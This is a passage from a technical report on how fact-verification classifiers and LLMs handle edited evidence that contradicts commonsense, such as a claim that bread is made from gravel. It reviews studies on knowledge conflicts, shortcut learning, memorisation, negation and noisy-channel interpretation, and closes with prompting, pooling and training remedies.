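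The edits change the correct answer but usually leave the story believable, so they provide indirect evidence about edits that also break commonsense. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. Still, GPT-4o's drop of 14 points shows that high accuracy on commonsense questions doesn't guarantee that a model will answer correctly after a small edit changes the answer.

### Conflicts between text and memory

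In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) come closest to comparing how recent LLMs respond to plausible and absurd evidence. They found questions on which a model consistently preferred one answer, then gave the model a passage that supported that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party. In one version of the task, the model was instructed to choose from four answers using only the passage.

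| Model | Supporting passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 38.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 48.9% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8% | 47.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4% | 70.2% | 41.6% |

Contradiction lowered every model's accuracy, but implausibility didn't always lower it further. Qwen2.5-14B lost another 29 points on the implausible passages, while Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B did better on them than on the plausible ones. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.2, a newer and much stronger model, scored about 31 points lower on the implausible passages than on the supporting ones. That drop is smaller than either Qwen model's but larger than Mistral-7B's or OLMo2-7B's, so a stronger model isn't necessarily less affected by a passage that conflicts with its prior.

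These edits change the correct answer and many break commonsense, so this is nearly direct evidence. The main weakness is that an LLM rewrote whole passages. It was also told to remove explanations from the implausible passages, so they differ in more than plausibility. Some are false rather than absurd, such as one in which the US Navy uses a torpedo in 1752. The results also seem sensitive to the prompt. In a follow-up with reworded instructions, Mistral-7B did better on the contradicting passages (53–58%) than on the supporting ones (44–46%), the reverse of its main result.

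The same models had far less trouble copying the sentence that answered the question. Qwen2.5-14B scored 78–81% on all three kinds of passage, on a measure that gives partial credit. Fact verification is probably closer to the harder task, because a classifier has to find the evidence and compare it with a claim.

When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, implausible text influenced its answers less than plausible text. Its accuracy was 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Giving implausible text less weight is sensible when the passage is a distraction, but in the gravel item the passage is the evidence, and the same tendency would lead to the wrong label.

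Sun and colleagues also found the problem in an LLM used as a classifier. GPT-4o was asked to compare answers with a reference answer and label them correct, partially correct or incorrect, without checking the facts. In one case, the passage claimed that people could treat a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil, and the reference answer to whether home treatment was possible was "yes". GPT-4o labelled a matching answer "incorrect" because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, its agreement with people was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two people. Because the sample was small, these results are better evidence that the failure occurs than of how often it occurs.

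Some questions require a model to combine a false premise with what it already knows. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gave GPT-4o and the reasoning version of GPT-5 an extra fact, then asked whether one event causes another. Accuracy was 90–100% when the fact agreed with common knowledge, but fell to near 50%, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question, when the fact contradicted it.

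That result probably overstates the difficulty of word-change tests. One example pairs the premise that excessive rain makes deserts expand with the question of whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The intended reasoning is that more desert means more cacti, but a careful reader could object that too much rain still kills a cactus. The premise leaves unclear which ordinary facts remain true. The gravel item doesn't require that judgment, because its evidence directly contradicts the claim.

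In contrast, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, September 2026) found almost no conflict. The study gave nine models with public weights short lists of facts to turn into sentences, along with false versions made by swapping in other names, places or dates of the same type. Sentences about false facts scored only 0.049 points lower for faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those about true facts. The models included Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 122B, so the result is more recent than most of the evidence above.

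The size of the effect depended on which LLM was the judge. The difference was 0.049 points with Kimi K3 and 0.177 with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which agreed less well with people. Compared with human ratings, even Kimi K3's scores favored true facts over false ones, by more than 0.049 points. The 0.049-point difference could therefore come from the judge rather than the models being judged.

Two features of this study made conflict between the inputs and the models' prior knowledge less likely. First, the facts concerned Czech and Slovak local knowledge, and a model can't have a strong prior about a fact it doesn't know. When the models had to sort the inputs into true, false and fictional, the best one was right only 54.2% of the time. Second, restating a fact is close to copying, the task on which Sun and colleagues found little effect. A few errors still followed the expected pattern.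 For example, when the input gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real date.

These differences may also explain why LLMs so readily followed absurd medical evidence in the bowling-ball study by Mo and colleagues, where no familiar answer competed with the one in the text. Sun and colleagues' questions and the gravel item both include a familiar answer as an option. A prompted classifier seems to do worst when the text contradicts a well-known fact that is offered as a possible answer.

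### Newer models and step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning has had mixed results, although it should help because the model can restate the evidence before choosing a label. Poddar and colleagues found no significant difference between prompts with and without a request to think step by step, but both prompts also told the model to respond with exactly one word, which may have left little room for reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) let models write out their steps on syllogisms. The models often reached the same biased answer anyway, even though the prompt explicitly told them to ignore plausibility. Their reasoning seemed logical but relied on real-world facts, such as that birds aren't cows.

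Training a model to reason at length before answering may help more than a prompt, but it isn't sufficient, since GPT-5 scored near chance on Yamin and colleagues' conflicting questions. The most encouraging result comes from *DERELAB* (August 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. It found a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. A version of Gemma 4 seemed to be an exception, but *DERELAB* attributes this to the order of the questions. Qwen3-32B showed much less of the bias with extended reasoning switched on. This evidence is indirect, because a conclusion formed earlier in a problem isn't the same as knowledge from training.

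*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models from four families with similar models that answer directly. It tested them for six biases in judgement, including anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts an estimate. The reasoning models weren't less biased, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. None of the six biases involves a conflict between a text and general knowledge, so the study is mainly a reason not to assume that more reasoning removes every kind of bias.

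By late 2026, the best LLMs have largely stopped rejecting valid syllogisms for having false conclusions, and larger LLMs restate false facts faithfully. GPT-5.2's loss of 31 points suggests that answering from an implausible passage remains a problem. There seem to be no comparable published results on attestation bias or absurd size comparisons for models released in 2026, so these models may or may not share the large failures of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A tester can partly check this with little effort by rerunning the random-premise test and Kondo and colleagues' size questions on a current model.

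## How to tell why a classifier failed

A classifier might answer "supported" to the gravel item for at least five reasons:

- It uses a benchmark shortcut, such as the number of words that the evidence and the claim share.
- Its world-knowledge prior, that bread contains wheat, outweighs the evidence.
- It has learned too little about the word "gravel" to treat it as different from wheat.
- Unfamiliar text of any kind pushes it towards "supported".
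- The tester's label is wrong, and "supported" is a defensible answer.

All five explanations predict correct answers on the original, the neutral edit and the volcano sentence, because "supported" is correct for all three. Only the barley sentence helps distinguish between the explanations, so the tester needs two extra items. One keeps the gravel evidence but changes the claim to "The bread is made from gravel", which makes "supported" correct. The other keeps the wheat claim but changes the evidence to "The volcano makes its bread only from barley", which is absurd even though its deciding word is ordinary.

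| Explanation | Barley evidence, wheat claim (refuted) | Gravel evidence, wheat claim (refuted) | Gravel evidence, gravel claim (supported) | Volcano and barley evidence, wheat claim (refuted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap shortcut | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| World-knowledge prior | usually right | wrong | wrong | unclear |
| Unknown word | right | wrong | right | right |
| Unfamiliar text | right | wrong | right | wrong |
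| Bad label | right | counted as wrong | right | right |

Only the prior predicts an error on the gravel claim, because general knowledge makes that claim look false. A shortcut based on the claim's wording would fail on barley, as overlap does, but its answer to the gravel claim would depend on how the training claims were worded.

An unknown word and a bad label produce the same results in the table, so each needs a further check. To test the word, the tester can use it in an ordinary context, such as the evidence "The path is covered only with gravel" and the claim "The path is covered with brick". A classifier that also gets this wrong probably has trouble with "gravel" itself, and it should make errors on the word in other sets too. To test the label, the tester can give the item to new readers under the rules for label checks.

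These patterns are tendencies, and several causes can act at once, so the tester should compare error rates over many sets. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of the plausible edits wrong and 45% of the absurd ones. A shortcut that affects both kinds equally could explain about 20 of the 45 percentage points, but not the other 25.

Unfamiliar text can cause large drops in accuracy that look like reliance on a shortcut. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, tested a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on MultiNLI on sentence pairs that share most of their words but aren't entailments. It got 93.6% right on such pairs from MultiNLI but 56.2% on those from HANS, a test set with sentence structures that are rare in MultiNLI. For BERT, the figures were 82.5% and 12.9%. Word overlap was high in both groups of pairs, so it can't explain the difference on its own. This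 evidence is indirect, since neither group contains edits chosen to be absurd.

Odd text can also push a model towards a single answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from MultiNLI items in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, up from 52% for the intact text. To correct for this, the researchers averaged the model's score for each answer over all items with the same kind of change, then subtracted that average before picking the highest score. The model kept 49% of its above-chance performance after the correction, compared with an apparent 22% before it.

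This correction works only if the correct labels are fairly balanced. If "refuted" is correct for every absurd edit, a perfect classifier will have a high average score for "refuted", and subtracting that average will turn some right answers into wrong ones. Adding items like the gravel claim solves this problem too.

### Is every single-word correlation a shortcut?

To check for shortcuts, a tester has to know which patterns count as shortcuts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in language understanding tasks, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. In what they call a competency problem, no word on its own makes any label more likely than another:

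P(label | word) = 1 / (number of labels)

Their main example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word predicts praise, but a competent reader also understands "hardly amazing" and a sarcastic "amazing", and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. They think the correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word in each way, and that a test of understanding should remove that correlation.

They also model how such correlations arise. Imagine a writer who starts with balanced examples but throws away a fraction r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". Among the remaining examples with that word, the share of positive ones is:

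P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0, the share is one half. If r is 0.5, it is two thirds, and if r is 1, every example is positive. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the bias, but it does make the bias easier to detect. Their test statistic for a word that appears n times is:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the share of the word's appearances that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is one third for SNLI. If 40% of a word's appearances are in contradictions, z is 2.0 for 200 appearances and 6.3 for 2,000. Because SNLI has 28,000 different words to test, only z values of about 5 or more count as significant.

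Gardner and colleagues found many more suspicious words in SNLI than earlier studies had, including "for", "to" and "near". They then gave a fine-tuned ALBERT model single-word inputs. Words strongly linked to a label raised that label's probability by 8–15 percentage points compared with weakly linked words. The researchers acknowledge that a model may treat a lone word differently from the same word in a sentence.

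Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that there are different kinds of correlation. Suppose reviewers usually like pizza, so in "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the label the same, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it, so only the correlation between "pizza" and the label is a shortcut in this report's sense.

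Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without predicting it. If reviews combine "was" or "wasn't" with "delicious" or "disappointing" in equal numbers, half of the reviews with "delicious" are positive and half are negative, so the word alone doesn't predict the label. But replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the label every time. A tester therefore can't tell from correlations alone whether a word affects the label.

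Joshi and colleagues turn the distinction into two probabilities:

- **Necessity:** how likely the label is to change if another word that fits the context replaces this one.
- **Sufficiency:** how likely the word is to produce the label when someone puts it into a text that lacks both the word and the label.

A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model must use it but can't rely on it alone. The same applies to "amazing", although its sufficiency is probably higher because most sentences that contain it are favourable.

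Gardner and colleagues' rule works better for the bread example. "Wheat" in the evidence is necessary for the label "supported", since most replacements would change the label, but we can't infer the label from "wheat" without reading the claim. In a balanced set of evidence and claims, "wheat" should appear equally often with both labels. If it doesn't, the correlation comes from how people built the set.

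The rule is thus a good target for designing a fact-verification test, but too broad as a definition of a shortcut. It also exposes a weakness in the matched sets. If every text with "gravel" has the label "refuted", then "gravel" itself predicts the label. Gardner and colleagues suggest that, for each word the edits affect, about half of those edits should change the label. In the contrast sets, the edits to BoolQ questions came close to this, and most correlations between single words and labels disappeared. Every edit to an IMDb review changed the label, and the correlations stayed about as strong as before.

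Removing correlations can go too far. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of a training set with four phrases: "very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good". No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would still leave longer combinations to memorise, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn.

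They also argue that some correlations are useful common sense. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader needs such default assumptions because texts leave so much out. Wheat is a sensible guess when a text doesn't mention the ingredients, but the gravel evidence does mention them, so this argument doesn't excuse the error on that item.

### Shortcuts or memorisation?

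If a tester takes seeds from a public benchmark, an LLM may also keep its old answer because its training data included the item and the original label. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, reports a similar problem in which models often missed changes to well-known passages and gave a familiar interpretation.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate memorisation from shortcuts in a study released in November 2026. They compared how much performance models kept after losing part of the text:

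retention = (score on changed text − chance) / (score on intact text − chance)

Systems that answered without step-by-step reasoning kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI when all the nouns were removed from the text, but only 14–29% on ANLI. MultiNLI is old and widely available, so memorisation was an obvious possible explanation.

The researchers first looked for signs of memorisation by searching for the benchmark texts in an earlier version of the OLMo models' training data, which are public. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of those from MultiNLI, the opposite of what memorisation would lead us to expect. They also made 80 comparisons between items whose premises they found and the rest. Only seven showed a reliable difference, and those went in both directions.

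They then made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two LLMs that were not being tested wrote most of the hypotheses. The LLMs followed MultiNLI's instructions for 168 items and had to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for another 148. The other 52 items paired different versions of real Wikipedia sentences. Volunteers checked all the labels.

None of the models could have memorised these items, so memorisation would not produce an advantage for the MultiNLI style. Shortcuts would produce one, but only while the cue words remain. Removing nouns leaves cue words such as "not" and "no" in place, but keeping only nouns and verbs removes them. The table shows retention for four of the eight models.

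| Model | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cues avoided | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cues avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |

All eight models kept more of their performance on MultiNLI-style items when the nouns were missing. The advantage reversed in all seven models that the researchers tested with only nouns and verbs. This is good evidence that LLMs use the cues, even though the researchers did not fine-tune them on MultiNLI.

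The evidence doesn't rule out memorisation of MultiNLI itself, especially in models with private training data. The fresh items also have weaknesses, since only one volunteer labelled most of them and the hypotheses that avoided cues were longer. The evidence bears at best indirectly on the gravel test, because deleting words damages a text without giving it a new, clear label.

The models didn't depend on the cues for ordinary text, since they scored 93–98% on intact items without cues. So a model that can make an inference may still use a shortcut when one is available.

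Another comparison in the study shows how to distinguish a shortcut from prior knowledge. BioASQ contains yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, with passages of evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the words of the questions alone, and it did no better than always giving the most common answer. Without the passages, LLMs still kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. Since the questions seem to contain no useful cues, the LLMs were probably using prior knowledge.

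A tester can do the same with the claims in a word-change test. If a simple classifier can predict the labels from the claims, the claims contain cues. If only an LLM can, its advantage probably comes from knowledge of the world. It is also worth writing new seeds after the model's training data were collected, because this rules out the possibility that the model saw the seeds in training.

### Evidence from inside models

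The checks so far use only a model's answers. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for the prior at work. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did this with 1,280 syllogisms. They first measured how much a plausible conclusion affected judgements of validity:

- effect for valid arguments = accuracy with plausible conclusions − accuracy with implausible ones
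- effect for invalid arguments = accuracy with implausible conclusions − accuracy with plausible ones
- content effect = average of the two

This measure avoids the problem with Poddar and colleagues' belief-bias score, because a program that calls every argument invalid gets zero. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 60.9% of those with an implausible one. Its content effect was 0.348, on a scale where 1 means plausibility completely determines the answer. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect to 0.096, and reduced Qwen3-14B's from 0.213 to 0.014.

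The researchers then looked for directions in each model's internal states, much as Lepori and colleagues did. They found one direction for validity and, from a separate true-or-false task, another for plausibility. In the two models they examined most closely, these two directions had a similarity of 0.48–0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction was much less similar to directions from two control tasks, with values of 0.10–0.13 or slightly below zero.

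The similarity could be a coincidence, so they also added or subtracted the plausibility direction in some late layers, which often reversed a model's judgement of validity. Models whose plausibility and validity directions were more similar also tended to have larger content effects. This suggests that plausibility affects the judgement. But step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect without making the directions clearly less similar, so the overlap can't be the whole explanation.

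Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from training text, where valid arguments usually start from true premises. The same could be true of fact verification, since evidence that refutes a familiar truth is rare. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared different syllogisms instead of replacing one deciding word, so their results are indirect evidence about the effect of word changes.

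Two studies of negation test such a change more directly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) tested six open-weight models on pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not" added. The models preferred the right answer in 92–97% of the prompts without negation but only 45–58% of those with it.

Adding "not" moved the odds towards the new correct answer in 95–98% of pairs, but often not far enough to change the model's answer. Part of the cause was that some attention heads in the later layers promoted words that often appear together. Switching off attention from a chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated prompts to 64–69%. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the researchers report the best layer for each model.

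In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues found the same failure in newer models in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They added a negation to questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same in 37–71% of cases (52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5).

Open-weight models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Inside Gemma 3 12B, one attention head retrieved the original answer by attending to words such as "Spain". After a successful negation, the share of its attention on these words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated its answer, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%, so the negation had an effect but was too weak to change the answer.

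Both studies are indirect evidence, because the models produced words instead of choosing labels and the edits were not meant to be absurd. Asking what isn't the capital of Spain is strange, though, and some readers might suspect a typing error. The studies still suggest a useful check for any classifier that reports probabilities. An invented example shows how it works.

| Item | Probability of "supported" before the edit | After the edit | Answer after the edit |
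|---|---|---|---|
| Bread and gravel | 0.98 | 0.70 | supported |
| A less familiar claim | 0.80 | 0.16 | refuted |

Both edits divide the odds by 21. For the bread claim, the odds of "supported" fall from 49 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, which isn't enough to change the answer. If a neutral edit barely moves the probability, the tester can conclude that the classifier responded to "gravel" but started with too much confidence in the old label. If the gravel edit had also barely moved it, the classifier would hardly have used the word. This distinction helps the tester choose a remedy, but "supported" is wrong in both cases.

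### When keeping the old label is reasonable

A reader who sees "The bakery makes its bread only from gravel" may decide that the author meant something else. Psychologists describe this as inference over a noisy channel. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, explain it with Bayes' rule:

P(intended sentence | sentence read) ∝ P(intended sentence) × P(sentence read | intended sentence)

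The first term on the right is how likely an author is to mean something, and the second is how likely that meaning is to end up as the words on the page. In the invented example below, authors describe the only ingredient in a bakery's bread. We assume that authors with any other meaning never write "gravel".

| What the author means | Authors per million | Chance of writing "gravel" | Gravel sentences per million |
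|---|---|---|---|
| The ingredient is wheat | 900,000 | 1 in 100,000, by a slip | 9 |
| The wheat bread is too hard | 40 | 1 in 10, as sarcasm | 4 |
| The ingredient is gravel | 2 | certain | 2 |

Only 2 of the 15 gravel sentences are literal reports. In the other 13, the bread contains wheat, so a reader who wants to know what the author meant, or what the bakery uses, should discount the word "gravel" and keep the label "supported".

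A reader told to judge only by the text should ignore the chance of a slip or a joke and answer "refuted," even if the author almost certainly meant wheat.

The numbers also depend on the source. If a careful editor made slips a hundred times rarer and removed sarcasm, there would be 0.09 slips for every 2 literal reports, and 96% of the gravel sentences would be literal. A classifier that discounts every surprising sentence would then be wrong even about what authors mean.

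People seem to make this kind of inference. Bader and Meng describe a 2013 experiment by Gibson and colleagues with sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Participants interpreted such sentences literally only about half the time, apparently because they assumed the word "to" was missing. They interpreted plausible versions correctly nearly 100% of the time.

In one of Bader and Meng's experiments, 78 participants interpreted implausible sentences more literally when these made up 50% of the material than when they made up 15%. This matters for the human baseline in a word-change test because people who read many absurd items in a row will learn to take them literally, while a classifier usually processes each item separately. The tester should report the proportion of absurd items and, if possible, also test people on a set where they are rare.

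People also assume some types of slip more readily than others. When answering yes-or-no questions, participants rarely assumed that two nouns had changed places, though they often swapped nouns when asked to correct a sentence. Replacing "wheat" with "gravel" probably looks less like a slip than dropping "to" does. "The bakery makes its bread only from heat" would be a poor test item because "heat" could be "wheat" with its first letter missing.

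Such an item could still help diagnose the failure. If a classifier is discounting likely slips, it should keep the label "supported" more often for "heat" than for "gravel". If it is a prompted LLM, it should also keep that label less often when the prompt mentions that an editor has checked the text. A classifier that follows its prior should not respond to either difference. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT nonliterally interpreted 92% of implausible sentences that seemed to lack "to", and fewer of those that seemed to have an extra "to". People show the same pattern, but OpenAI has since replaced the model tested.

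Models may also rely more on plausibility when they have to do a second task. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed sums into sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini lost more accuracy on implausible sentences than on plausible ones when they also had to solve the sums. Four other models, including GPT-4.1, did worse on implausible sentences when the sums were present, even if they could ignore them. A tester should therefore ask for one label at a time and keep unrelated text out of the prompt.

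A sentiment classifier can be right to discount a word, as in the earlier example of the "delightful" spilled soup. *Introducing RISC*, which presents a set of videos for testing social perception, cites research suggesting that the more a remark differs from what people expected, the more likely they are to hear it as sarcasm.

Failures in fact verification are harder to judge when the classifier is fine-tuned, because its training examples may never have covered absurd evidence. We can fairly say that such a classifier fails the text-only task, but it is less fair to call its answer irrational. That criticism is fairer when a prompted LLM ignores an explicit instruction to judge only by the text.

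### Does a failure show that a model can't reason?

One argument that it does is that the barley and gravel items require the same step, noticing that the ingredient in the evidence excludes the one in the claim. A system that reasoned from the text alone would take that step whatever the ingredient. If a classifier takes it for barley but not for gravel, and the label and the word are sound, its answer depends on what is familiar as well as on what follows from the text. Gardner and colleagues' idea of competence also supports this, since a competent reader can understand almost any well-formed sentence, including new ones.

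The opposing argument is that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Zhou and colleagues found that models registered "not" in nearly every pair but answered wrongly about half the time, and that disabling part of a model improved its answers. Plausibility also affects people's judgements, and few would conclude from this that people can't reason. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that a benchmark score neither confirms nor refutes understanding, which they treat as a matter of degree.

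The disagreement is partly about what "can reason" means. If it means the model contains a process that produces the right inference under some conditions, then success on the barley items is good evidence for it, and failure on the gravel items doesn't cancel that evidence. If it means the model reliably follows the text when the text conflicts with what it has learned, then repeated failures on the gravel items are strong evidence against it.

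The second meaning matters more to someone who uses a classifier to check claims, because an internal ability that doesn't affect the answer doesn't help them. But if a classifier fails on gravel bread, they still have to test it on true reports of surprising events to find out whether it rejects those too.

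## How to train or prompt for the right response, and how to retest

A classifier's user can change the prompt or the text through a web service, but needs the model's weights to adjust its internal states or train it further. The remedies below start with those that need the least access. No study seems to have tried any of them on edits that both change the label and break commonsense, so the evidence for them is indirect.

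### Changing the prompt

The easiest remedy for a prompted LLM is to define the labels and explain how to treat the evidence. *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) shows how much the prompt's wording can matter. Two Llama models were given 300 arguments, half of them valid and most of them from Reddit, and labelled each as valid or fallacious.

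| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Valid arguments flagged | Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy | Valid arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question: is there a fallacy? | 72.3% | 54.0% | 63.0% | 74.0% |
| Four labelled examples | 89.0% | 20.7% | 82.7% | 34.0% |
| Definitions of both labels | 94.3% | 9.3% | 90.0% | 18.7% |

The plain question may have done badly because its wording implies there is a fallacy to find. For the gravel item, the prompt can repeat the annotators' rules to take the evidence as true and ignore what usually happens. That may not be enough, since the models in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* often gave biased answers despite an instruction to ignore plausibility.

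Another option is to remove the familiar content before the model judges the text. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that converting syllogisms into an abstract structure greatly reduced the effect of believability without heavy fine-tuning. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, a small Qwen model only translated each syllogism into formulas, and a theorem prover (a program that applies the rules of logic) checked whether the conclusion followed.

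For the bread item, this would mean replacing "gravel" with A and "wheat" with B. But the reader could then take A to be a kind of B, so someone has to add that nothing is both A and B. If another LLM adds this, that LLM has done the step the test was meant to check.

### Rewriting the premise and pooling the answers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, offer a remedy for attestation bias, the tendency to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis is true. The bias does little harm when the premise is true as well, because anything that a true premise entails is also true. Their method therefore replaces the premise with true ones:

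1. The LLM names the type of each thing in the premise, such as a medicine or an animal. This matters because "kills" means something different for a medicine and a disease than for a person and an animal.
2. It writes about ten new premises that it treats as true, with the same relation and types but different things.
3. It judges whether each new premise entails the hypothesis, after the same replacements in the hypothesis.
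4. A program averages the probabilities of "entailment".

One inference in the paper is that if lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay. Replacing "lions" with "cows" makes both statements true, so general knowledge now supports the correct label.

The researchers tested the method on 1,784 items from Levy/Holt. In the table, a score of 0 means no better than always answering "entailment", and 100 is perfect.

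| Model and method | All items | Bias favours the correct label | Bias favours the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 23.9 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5, pooled answers | 35.5 | 56.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, asked directly | 36.7 | 81.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, pooled answers | 50.9 | 69.6 | 23.8 |

The gap between the last two columns shrank from over 80 points to about 46 for both models, but for GPT-3.5 most of the reduction came from doing worse on the items where the bias had helped. Pooling also takes about ten queries per item, plus the queries needed to write the new premises, although a single rewritten premise gave part of the gain. Pooling strengthened the models' bias towards "entailment" when the premise contains the rarer phrase, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the LLM's choice of popular names. It can also fail when the hypothesis is true in every version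 but doesn't follow from the premise.

The gravel item would need a different kind of rewriting, because the method changes the things and keeps the relation between them, but this item's label depends on the things. An LLM could turn the item into evidence that a jeweller makes rings only from silver and a claim that the rings are made from gold. General knowledge doesn't strongly favour either metal. But to choose two materials that exclude each other, the LLM has to recognise that gravel excludes wheat, and an LLM that can do this could probably have labelled the original item.

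### Editing a known shortcut in the test text

If the tester knows what the shortcut is, they can vary it and average the answers. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, developed this approach. Suppose a sentiment classifier has learned to associate "Spielberg" with praise. An editing model writes one version of the review for each value of the shortcut, such as "Spielberg" and another director's name, and the classifier labels them all:

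pooled probability = sum over shortcut values s of (weight of s × probability of "positive" for the version with s)

The weights add up to 1. Under the researchers' assumptions, the shortcut shifts the classifier's log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the rest of the text:

classifier's log-odds = log-odds without the shortcut + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s | positive) / P(s | negative)]

In an invented example, the log-odds without the shortcut are −1, a 27% probability of "positive". "Spielberg" adds 2 and the other name subtracts 2, so the classifier gives 73% for the version with "Spielberg" and 5% for the other. With equal weights, the average is 39%, so the label is "negative" whichever name was in the original review. The average is still higher than 27%, but equal weights always rank the reviews in the right order if the assumptions hold.

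The researchers fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data in which a shortcut strongly predicted the label. One value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. They then reversed this pattern in the test data. In one task, the models judged solutions to maths problems, and the shortcut was a stated opinion on whether the solution was correct. In the other, the models distinguished attorneys from paralegals in biographies, and the shortcut was the person's gender.

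The score here is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. When the fine-tuning covered both the texts and the labels, averaging raised the score from 0.06 to 0.73 for maths and from 0.27 to 0.93 for occupations. Fine-tuning on balanced data gave 0.69 for maths and 0.94 for occupations. Without any fine-tuning, averaging raised the maths score from 0.11 to 0.61 but the occupation score only from 0.76 to 0.79.

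This method needs the classifier's probabilities and one query for each value of the shortcut. It doesn't work on the word "gravel" itself, because the wheat and gravel versions have different correct labels, and averaging their probabilities would mix the two labels. It is more useful for shortcuts elsewhere in the text.

### Adjusting internal states

A researcher with access to a model's internals can try to weaken the effect of plausibility directly. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted each model's plausibility direction from its validity direction. Simply adding the result to the model's internal states didn't remove the content effect, so they looked for the layer where the intervention reduced the effect and lowered accuracy by at most 5%. At the best layer, the content effect often fell to near zero, and accuracy often improved.

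*Abstract Activation Spaces* describes small add-on networks trained to turn the internal state for "All flowers need water" into the one for "All X need Y". Users can switch the networks off for other tasks. Both methods target syllogisms, whose validity depends only on their form. Fact verification also depends on what words mean, so removing content could discard information that the classifier needs.

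### Training on label-changing edits

Someone who can fine-tune the model can add edited texts to its training data. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a simple statistical model to explain why this should help. A hidden cause z affects two features of a text. One feature, x₁, determines the label y, and the other, x₂, is a shortcut. With every strength and variance set to 1, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ as independent random noise:

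x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃

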